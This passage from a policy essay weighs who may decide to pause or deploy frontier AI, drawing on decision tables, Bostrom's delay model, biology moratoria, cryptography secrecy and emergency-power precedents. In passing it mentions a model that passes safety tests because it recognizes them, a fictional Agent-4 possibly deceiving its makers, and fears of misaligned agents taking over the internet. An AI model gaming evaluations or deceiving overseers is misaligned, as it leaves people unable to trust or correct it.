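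Raz's theory, which bases authority on helping people do what they already have reason to do, comes closest to deriving a right to decide from the mathematics, and the 2013 version notes the parallel. Five companies that sincerely want to avoid harming the world would do so more reliably by obeying a joint vote than by each deciding alone. The vote therefore has some claim to authority over the companies, and a company that defied it would be doing wrong by its own standards. But the vote has that claim because it corrects the companies' mistakes about when to act, so a vote to go ahead gives the rest of the world no reason to accept the risk.

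Conformity can also make a powerful group more dangerous. The 2013 version of "The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could end it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss decides for himself whether to leave. An agreement among AI companies to act only together would protect the public from the most reckless company, but it would also make it harder for the most cautious one to break away.

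## Whether a pause needs the same authority as a deployment

If an AI company pauses work on a system that would have cured a disease, some patients will die because of a decision they didn't consent to. Few people would call the pause a seizure of power, even though the company can make that decision without asking anyone. But if a few executives have no right to risk everyone's lives by going ahead, perhaps they also have no right to stop when some people will die as a result.

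In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown but acknowledges that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Some critics warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since old age and disease will kill us all within decades. He puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these, a one-year pause would result in nearly 62 million more deaths. Slow clinical trials would not reduce that number, because the pause would delay the whole schedule, including the trials, by a year. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, the pause would still result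 in about 6 million more.

People do not always need permission to do something that deprives others of a benefit. If a drug company abandons a promising cancer treatment, patients may die, yet the company needs nobody's consent, because the patients had no right to make it continue. An AI company that pauses its own work is in much the same position. A government that orders every company to stop needs more authority, because it prevents willing researchers from helping willing patients. Elected governments have that authority over companies in their territory, and they use it whenever they ban a drug.

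In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", and asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He sets no such condition for leaving it unbuilt, and a dying patient could reasonably ask why. The usual answer is that people can end a mistaken pause but cannot reverse some deployments.

### What waiting is worth

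Suppose a company has built a system that has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Deploying it would be worth +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. On average, deploying now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10.

Suppose waiting a year costs 10 but lets the company learn whether the system is safe. The company then either deploys a safe system and gains 100, or scraps a dangerous one and loses only the cost of waiting. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 100 − 10, or +80. But if the company learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble as before and is 10 worse off.

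| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | −10 |
| Never deploy | 0 |
| Wait, learn whether the system is safe, then choose | +80 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and passes all safe ones | +60 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | −20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then give up | −10 |
| Deploy now, if a recall would limit the loss to 50 | +85 |

The last row shows why companies can reasonably release most software first and fix it later. If a company can cheaply recall a product that turns out to be bad, releasing it is a better test than waiting. The case for waiting depends on the harm being irreversible and on somebody learning something in the meantime.

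Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight and believes that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also says society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI. People might therefore learn during a pause both how large the risks are and which ones they are willing to accept. After a fatal deployment, they could no longer give or refuse their consent.

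Bostrom has calculated how long it would be worth waiting before launching superintelligence if the world could choose. His basic model assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, which implies a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of delay. It also assumes that safety research reduces the risk of the launch killing everyone by a fixed proportion each year. In this model, the best delay depends on the starting risk and how fast it falls.

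| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| A tenth | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The first row illustrates the same point as the example, that a delay which doesn't reduce the risk only lets more people die of other causes. But the case for launching at a 95% risk also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people value later years 3% less for each year they have to wait, launching is never the best choice in the model when the risk is 50% or more and isn't falling.

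The basic model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its 2.5% death rate would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. With the real rate of about 0.75%, Bostrom's formula changes the eight-month wait in the table to about 11 years, or somewhat less after accounting for the aging of today's population.

Bostrom adds that safety tests are worth having only if the people in charge will act on the results. A committee that planned to deploy regardless of the results would gain nothing by waiting for them.

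### Pauses that go wrong

A pause is irreversible for a patient who dies during it. But an AI catastrophe would kill the same patient, along with everyone a later cure might have saved, so deployment still risks the greater irreversible loss. This argument is weaker if the pause itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

That could happen, for example, if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on. Suppose the careless company's system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the careful company could keep it off the market by deploying first. With the payoffs above, the careful company should still wait unless there is more than a 43% chance that its rival will deploy in the meantime.

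How long the leader in AI can safely pause depends on how fast others catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. The numbers are illustrative, but the result suggests that a leader could pause for some months without losing its place.

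If both sides pause, cheating gets easier over time, because each side's stock of chips keeps growing and a secret project could reach the frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six after two years, and the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, or nearly 32 if inspections cost half as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a five-year pause, a cheater would need only 1/243 as much computation at the end as at the beginning. The proposal nevertheless favours conservative limits, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and it warns that five years might not be long enough.

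A pause in development may also leave an existing danger in place. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the risk of building a stronger system from the risk of using the current one. In its scenario, AI research takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, with a 75% risk of catastrophe over that period. If developers pause for 12 months at the start and move their research computing power to safety work, the risk falls to 15%. After about month 17, a pause adds to the risk, because the current system is already dangerous and little development is left for a pause to make safer. The worried researchers in *AI 2027* asked OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, which would have dealt with both kinds of risk.

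Bostrom prefers a late pause, after developers have the finished system to study but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to advance unusually fast in the first few months of that stage, while Gan's main scenario assumes that it is equally productive throughout. Nobody has tested which assumption is more accurate.

Pauses can also last too long. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials might likewise find a reason to postpone every launch date, especially if they are healthy and able to wait. He thinks the danger is greatest with a tightly enforced global ban, since no rival could end it. A single leader's pause ends when somebody catches up, which makes it the easiest to reverse but also the least protective.

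### The reversal test

People may also favour a pause simply because they prefer things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews evidence that this preference is common. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a swap. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half would have been expected to prefer the other gift.

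The test requires anyone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something to explain why the present amount is best. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. Few people who oppose raising it would want to lower it, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were exactly right.

Supporters of a pause can fail this test if they oppose more capable AI but would not give up any of the AI they already have. An executive can fail it too, by thinking it would be bad to either slow AI down or speed it up without explaining why competition between companies has produced exactly the right pace. Each side can accuse the other of status quo bias, because a pause preserves today's technology and continuing preserves today's rate of change.

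In a second version of the test, a lucky discovery doubles the pace of AI research. Suppose we thought companies should slow down enough to cancel its effect, and should continue to hold back after the effect had worn off. We would then have a good reason to slow down today, even without a discovery.

Bostrom and Ord allow several replies to the test, including that changing course may take too much money and effort, as it might if the United States switched to metric units, and that the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. They also concede the test is less decisive for very large changes. Launching a superintelligence is about as large as a change can be, so someone who likes today's chatbots can oppose the launch without being biased. The test also concerns only which outcome is best, so passing it would not give anyone the right to decide.

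### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice stopped potentially dangerous research and later resumed it. Researchers themselves began the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how the biochemist Paul Berg organized a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which asked scientists in a letter published on 26 July to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy.

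The committee had no power over other laboratories, but its members had every right to stop their own experiments and ask their colleagues to do the same, and that was enough. At the Asilomar conference seven months later, scientists narrowed the ban and partly lifted it, according to *Trust in Science*. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organized that meeting, while states created the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later.

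The scientists' authority to resume was weaker than their authority to stop, because they were letting themselves do work that might endanger people outside the laboratory, who had no vote at Asilomar. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a further pause on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. The residents let the work proceed with extra safeguards.

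The second pause came from the government on 17 October 2014, when the White House science office and the Department of Health and Human Services halted new funding for certain "gain-of-function" research. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes this research as experiments intended to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Accidents at federal laboratories had prompted officials to reconsider the risks, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

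Officials relied on the government's right to decide how to spend its own money, and did not ban privately funded work. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that they could only ask researchers who already had grants to stop. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) said the government expected to finish its review in 2015, but the pause lasted until 19 December 2017, when the National Institutes of Health lifted it because a new system for reviewing such projects was ready.

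The pause was also incomplete. The institutes' director said they had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Some scientists still doubted that the benefits of the work outweighed its dangers.

Both pauses ended, which is some evidence against the fear that pauses become permanent. But they covered only a few kinds of experiment, and influential researchers were eager to resume. A pause on frontier AI would stop part of a huge industry, which would presumably press even harder to restart.

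### Few to stop, many to go ahead

Any passenger on a train can pull the emergency cord, but only the crew can start the train again. Passengers accept this rule because an emergency stop may save their lives, and a needless one delays them only a few minutes. A board that controlled a dangerous AI system could adopt a similar rule, under which a minority could stop the system but only a large majority could let it run.

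Suppose five board members must judge the system in the example above, and each has an independent 16% chance of being wrong, as in the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse. Approving a dangerous system does 1,000 units of harm. Stopping a safe one does 100 units if the stop is permanent, or 10 if it lasts a year and the system is then found to be safe.

| Votes needed to proceed | Dangerous system approved | Safe system stopped | Average loss, permanent stop | Average loss, one-year stop |
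|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% | 16.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% | 52.1 | 5.2 |

If a stop lasts only a year, requiring four votes to proceed is the best of these rules. If the stop is permanent, a simple majority is better, because a board that needed four votes would too often reject a safe and useful system. Requiring unanimity is worse than requiring four votes in both cases, since it gives every member a veto. The case for letting a few people stop AI therefore depends on the stop being temporary.

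A rule of this kind would have changed the outcome in *AI 2027*. If continuing had required seven votes out of ten, the six members who wanted to keep using Agent-4 would have lost. But the rule would have had to cover continued use as well as new deployments, because OpenBrain was already using Agent-4 and the researchers had to win a vote to stop it.

It also matters who can order a pause. Freese (2026), in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, argues that it should be someone who isn't competing, because a company's money and reputation depend on continuing. But outsiders can have interests too. A rival's ally, for example, could use a brief pause to help the rival catch up.

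A few people need relatively little authority to pause a system briefly, because they leave the main decision to others. If they could renew the pause indefinitely, they would be making that decision themselves, and patients waiting for a cure could fairly object that nobody had elected them. Two inspectors might be enough to switch off a suspect system for a month, but keeping it off for years should require agreement from people with a much better claim to represent everyone harmed by the delay.

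## Speed, secrecy and expertise as reasons for a small circle

A group that could speak for everyone would be slow to gather and prone to leaks, and most of its members could not understand a technical report on a misbehaving model. Defenders of a small circle can therefore argue that consulting the public would take too long, be dangerous, or produce an answer of little value.

These arguments could justify letting a few people carry out a rule about AI or letting them choose the rule, which is quite different. A firefighter decides which door to break down without asking anyone, because the fire would spread in the meantime. But the rule that fire crews may break down doors was made by a legislature, which had plenty of time.

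### Treebeard and the 60 days

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. In four years, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. Congress can take that long to pass a single law, though Amodei grants that legislatures are often slow for good reasons.

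In his September essay, Amodei added that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass will come too late to prevent this.

In November he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, favours speeding up the government instead, with firm legal deadlines for regulators, and cites a plan by Senator Mark Kelly to give federal agencies six months to publish AI safety standards.

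| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| US bank rescue of 2008, from the Treasury's request to a signed law | 13 days |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model may help improve its successors | 14 days |
| Wait that Amodei proposes for the industry | 60 to 90 days |
| Irish assembly on abortion, from first hearing to vote | 5 months |
| Kelly's deadline for safety standards | 6 months |
| French climate assembly, from first meeting to proposals | 8 months |
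| Irish abortion reform, from first hearing to referendum | 18 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |

Recruiting a citizens' assembly and getting its verdict would take longer than 60 to 90 days. An assembly that already had its members might finish in that time, since five weekends in a row take about a month. Frightened legislators can also act quickly, though they can write bad laws. Congress passed the bank rescue in 13 days, even though the House voted it down once.

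The wait would also give the public less time than it seems to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. A 60-day wait for each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. The delays are short because a company can continue its research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

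How much time people need depends on what they are deciding. Sixty days might be enough for specialists to decide whether one new model is safe to use, and governments could hardly hold a referendum on each one. Whether companies should let AI improve itself at all is a much older question. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing ever better machines, so governments have had about 60 years to consult people about it.

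### Who is in a hurry

Häggström, the mathematician who compared AI releases to jumping a lifting bridge, also compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and he first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50. After learning of the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

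AI development may be moving too fast for wider consultation, but that could also be a reason to slow it down. Similarly, a driver may be right that the car is going too fast to discuss the route, and a passenger who wants a say may still be right that the driver should slow down.

Criminal law treats self-made emergencies similarly. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law of many American states, people who recklessly cause an emergency cannot plead necessity against a charge of recklessness. They should still do whatever will cause the least harm. If the edge of the canyon suddenly appears, the driver should swerve without taking a vote, but that does not entitle him to keep driving at 90 afterwards.

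An AI company can reply that it did not create the hurry alone and cannot end it alone. That defence is reasonable for one company but weaker for all of them together. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and blames the haste on a few companies' race for customers and investors' money. Anthropic was advertising a $30 trillion market while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. But Amodei cites the speed of AI mainly to ask for a law that would slow his own company, which is a much better use of the argument than asking people to leave the decision to him.

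The heads of rival companies backed Amodei's call on 12 September. But he had noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support, and the government did not want to slow down.

### The race with China

Its main reason was China. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, and Chinese companies kept going at full speed, American companies could lose their lead during a four-month delay that bound only them. Amodei shares this worry, and opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

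The day after the companies endorsed a slowdown, President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that he said guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen". He also insisted that he was not downplaying the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

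Two days later Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans "should not be scared" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He accepted that AI carries risks but said the United States had to keep its lead, according to 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on CBS. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

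Johnson's second claim does not follow from his first. The United States could race China under rules written by Congress, just as it builds warships with money Congress approves. If Vance is right to suspect the companies' motives, that is as good a reason to make them follow rules as it is to keep them from writing the rules.

A race that lasts for years in full view is also a poor excuse for skipping a public decision. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union ran through eleven presidential elections, and candidates argued about it in most of them. Voters can understand that slowing AI development might let China win. They can also decide how much danger they would accept to prevent that, and some might accept a great deal.

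Leaders on each side can use the other's haste to justify their own. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see both American camps as trying to contain China. Somebody would have to find out whether the rival would stop if asked, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project suggests a way in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

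Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down only in the United States would not be enough. He may be too hopeful about China, but the White House has already agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so some cooperation is possible. Yet according to Kornbluh, Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. A government that has not seriously tried to end a race cannot treat it as an emergency that someone else imposed.

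The need for speed can justify letting a few officials respond to a rival within days, under instructions from others, but it doesn't justify letting them decide how large a risk of extinction is worth taking to stay ahead.

### The cryptography pause

Secrecy is a better reason for a small circle when the information itself is dangerous. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics.

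AI companies told the government about their work on breaking encryption, and few people outside the government knew for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, was alarmed, and officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause it. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had held off since October, that Google had all but stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too, though VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab complied.

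A public debate in October about which codes were weak would have helped thieves, because banks and hospitals cannot replace their encryption quickly. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish replacing theirs. Merely announcing that a weakness exists can help an attacker, who then knows it is worth looking for.

On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the weaknesses existed and said they were not an immediate threat. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The public could therefore learn why it should change its codes without attackers learning how to break them. Withholding the methods clearly protects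 people, but it is less clear that withholding the dates does, since they would also show how long the companies and the government had kept quiet.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose such discoveries. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes delaying disclosure from slowing the research. People trust a code because experts have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian likewise told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies' own account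 supports her, because if two labs found the weaknesses separately, a third could too.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. A delay that long would use up about two thirds of a 90-day lead over a rival. The pause may still have been wise if it prevented a theft, but people outside the circle cannot tell whether it did.

### Keeping a secret openly

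The political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that some policies citizens might well approve would fail if officials carried them out in public. Yet citizens cannot approve or reject a policy hidden from them. Thompson argues that officials may keep the details secret if the decision to do so was itself public. For example, a town can openly debate whether its police should use unmarked cars, then let the police keep the number plates secret.

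Under an American patent law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to publish an invention if doing so would endanger national security. Each order lasts a year unless the government renews it, and the inventor can appeal and seek compensation. In 1978 the government imposed such an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device. He and his university knew which law the order was based on, and the government withdrew it soon after they protested.

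The NSA's handling of AI fails Thompson's test. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and cannot say why officials keep it hidden. A thief would learn very little from a law stating which agency can block a model, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal.

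VandeHei nevertheless calls the government's response to the cryptography findings "smart, proactive thinking", and he may be right. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreigners by exploiting weaknesses that defenders would want to fix. It knew for years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows and spied with a tool that exploited it. Hackers obtained and published the tool, and in 2017 other attackers used it to disable computers in British hospitals. The NSA's public warning in December suggests that it put defence first this time, but voters should not have to rely on its goodwill in future.

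The secrecy argument also covers fewer decisions than people might expect. The public mainly needs to know how dangerous a system might be, who would benefit from it and who is deciding, and can be told this without revealing the weights, code or attack methods a thief would want. In *AI 2027*, telling the world that Agent-4 might be deceiving its makers would mostly have embarrassed OpenBrain and would not have helped anybody build a copy.

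### Knowing better

Suppose a model passes every safety test, but its makers suspect that it passed because it recognized the tests. Specialists might need weeks to find out. Most voters and most members of Congress could not follow the evidence, which is a reason to leave the decision to experts, as airline passengers leave the landing to the pilot.

The philosopher David Estlund, who named the expert/boss fallacy, divides the case for rule by experts into three claims in *Democratic Authority* (2008): political questions have better and worse answers, some people know the answers better than others, and those people should therefore be in charge. He accepts the first two and denies that the third follows. In his view, nobody may rule others without a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even choosing the best-educated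 people would not settle that disagreement, because they might share a bias that nobody has noticed.

AI experts are probably biased towards building superintelligence, because people who think nobody should build it seldom take jobs building it, and those who come to think so tend to leave. Experts also disagree widely about the danger. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Others with similar training think the danger is remote, so whoever chose a panel of experts could largely determine its conclusion.

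Jason Brennan argues for the other side in *Against Democracy* (2016). A defendant has a right not to be imprisoned by a jury that ignored or didn't understand the evidence. Brennan thinks people have a similar right to competent decisions whenever the stakes are high, and that an ignorant electorate violates it. It would be strange to care about competence in a burglary trial but not in a vote where a mistake could kill everyone, including those who voted against it.

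Brennan's principle is persuasive, but as he acknowledges, showing that one group is unfit to decide does not give another group the right to decide. If a court throws out a verdict because the jury slept through the trial, the fingerprint expert does not gain the authority to decide the case. AI executives might also fail Brennan's test, since nobody has a record of judging superintelligence correctly.

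The serious harm that mistakes could cause is a better argument for requiring approval from both experts and the public than for letting experts decide alone. Suppose experts misjudge 10% of systems and the public misjudges 30%, and their errors are independent. Experts deciding alone would approve 10% of dangerous systems. If both had to approve, only 3% would get through, so even fairly poor public judgment would add protection. But requiring both would also stop 37% of safe systems, compared with 10% for experts alone.

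Under the losses assumed earlier for a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous, requiring both approvals cuts the average loss from 10.9 to 6.3 if a mistaken stop lasts a year, but raises it from 19 to about 36 if the stop is permanent. The public would also add little if it just repeated what the experts told it.

Starr proposed a division of labour for nuclear power in which the public would decide how much risk to tolerate. Experts would probably still have to help draft any limit on AI, because a limit based on the wrong measurement could be useless within a year. They could then block any system they judged to be over the limit.

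### Everything at once

The three arguments are most persuasive together. A lab might learn on a Friday night that its newest model can break the encryption banks use, and that a rival is days away from the same discovery. A few people would then have to act before Monday, without telling the public and on evidence few others could follow. They would have to improvise if no law covered the case.

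The NSA and the labs could say they were in roughly this position in the summer of 2026. By December they had had several months, and the agency was considering much longer-lasting rules. According to Reuters' sources, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. The NSA had shown its proposals to the companies but not to the public, and Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or who would enforce them.

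Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the power to decide who sees such work and when. An elected government has a better claim to that power than OpenAI. But Congress could debate who needs a clearance and who sees the work first without learning how to break any codes.

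## Emergency powers and wartime precedents

Governments have long had emergency powers, which let a few people act outside ordinary procedures for the length of a crisis. These people can act before anyone else can debate the matter, so an AI company or a president facing a crisis over a weekend might want such powers. The better versions set strict conditions on who could declare the crisis, who could use the powers and when the powers ended.

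### A dictator for six months

*The Emergency Constitution* (Bruce Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Roman Republic appointed a dictator, who was a temporary official. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to name one. They sometimes chose him together and sometimes drew lots for the right to choose, but a consul could never name himself. Consuls who declared an emergency had to hand power to someone else, so they had good reason not to exaggerate the danger.

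The dictator usually had a particular task, such as defeating an invader, and at most six months to do it. He could have people executed, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and gave up the office about two weeks later. About ninety men served as dictator over three hundred years, and none of them stayed beyond six months or named another dictator as he left.

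These rules worked only while powerful men obeyed them. In 82 BC, after Rome had gone 120 years without a dictator, the general Sulla, backed by his army, became dictator with no time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Ackerman does not want to revive the Roman dictatorship. Consuls served for only a year, but modern countries choose experienced politicians to lead them, and it would be odd to replace a Winston Churchill just when a war began. A country could still follow Rome by having one body declare an emergency and another use the emergency powers.

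### Acting first and answering later

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that the executive needs "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against it. Legislatures, he thought, were often too slow for a crisis, and no law could foresee every accident. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. The people judge afterwards whether a ruler used this power for their benefit. If a ruler abuses it and no court or parliament can settle the matter, the people may "appeal to heaven", which in practice meant revolt.

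Two American law professors, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, have defended a modern version. As Ackerman explains, they think officials in a violent crisis may do better to break the law openly than to stretch it. The officials could then face legal penalties unless their fellow citizens approved what they had done. This approach keeps bad precedents out of the law, but Ackerman fears that officials who treated lawbreaking as a virtue would stir up more panic to stay in power.

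Locke's approach suits an AI company that breaks its contracts by shutting down a system it suspects is dangerous, because its customers can sue and a court can decide whether the danger was real. The approach is much less suited to a decision to keep the system running, because in the worst case nobody would be left to judge that decision.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, wrote in 1922, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that because no law can list every danger in advance, somebody must decide when the ordinary rules stop applying, and that person has the final power whatever the constitution says. In Germany, for example, the decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell.

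Schmitt's claim is about who has power, and does not show that they have a right to it. But it is a useful warning about AI companies' safety rules. If a company can decide for itself that competition excuses it from a rule, it has to follow the rule only for as long as it wants to. Schmitt was wrong, though, to suggest that one person must decide when an exception applies. The Romans divided that decision between the Senate and the consuls, and gave the resulting power to a third party.

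### Votes that get harder to win

Ackerman wrote his proposal after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted a government to be able to act quickly after a terrorist attack, mainly by detaining suspects on less evidence than usual, without keeping those powers permanently. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators approved it for another two or three months. Every later extension would last two months, and the required majority would rise to 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

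In a legislature of 100 members, with the longer start and a first approval of two months, the votes would go like this.

| Period | Votes needed | Opposition votes needed if the president's party has 55 seats |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | None | None |
| Next two months | 51 | None |
| Next two months | 60 | 5 |
| Next two months | 70 | 15 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 25 |

A president with 55 loyal members can win the first vote without the opposition. After six and a half months, the president also needs 25 of the 45 opposition members, and any 21 legislators can end the emergency. A president who expects to need those votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who were afraid to look weak just after the attack can vote for the emergency once or twice and then oppose extending it.

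Ackerman also prevents the president from letting an emergency expire and starting a new one the next day to reset the vote requirement. If an emergency lapses when an extension needs 80 votes, the requirement for a new one falls a step every two months instead of returning immediately to 51.

A president who needs the opposition's votes will also be tempted to hide mistakes from it. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The committees would have immediate access to every document and would decide how much to make public. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would have to publish a report within a year.

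South Africa has a simpler version. A simple majority of the National Assembly can approve the initial period, but each extension of up to three months needs 60%. Ackerman points out that this may be too low. In the 1999 election the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, 26 more than it needed to extend an emergency on its own. Under an 80% rule, it would have needed 54 votes from other parties. Poland allows 90 days and a single extension of 60 days, after which the emergency must end even if the crisis continues. Ackerman thinks this fixed limit encourages governments to break the law.

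Ackerman designed his emergency powers system for terrorism, which he thinks does not threaten the survival of established Western democracies. For a threat that does, he concedes that giving the executive a blank cheque "may well be a plausible response". An official who wanted unchecked power over AI could quote this concession, but the reason for granting such power is that the executive will use it to end the threat. That does not justify letting officials create one by deploying a dangerous AI system.

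### What governments do with emergency powers

Modern governments have used emergency powers often enough for economists to study the results. *Contracting for Catastrophe* reports that about 70% of countries had emergency provisions in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90% did by 2000. Ninety-nine governments declared a state of emergency during the first wave of Covid.

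Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, or 13%, unlawful. They found that autocracies broke their own constitutions more often than democracies did, and that unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. In most cases, governments therefore followed their constitutions, although some constitutions allow them to do a great deal in an emergency.

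They found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, which is awkward for Ackerman. Perhaps some leaders who face an extra vote ignore it, in which case adding more votes would not restrain them.

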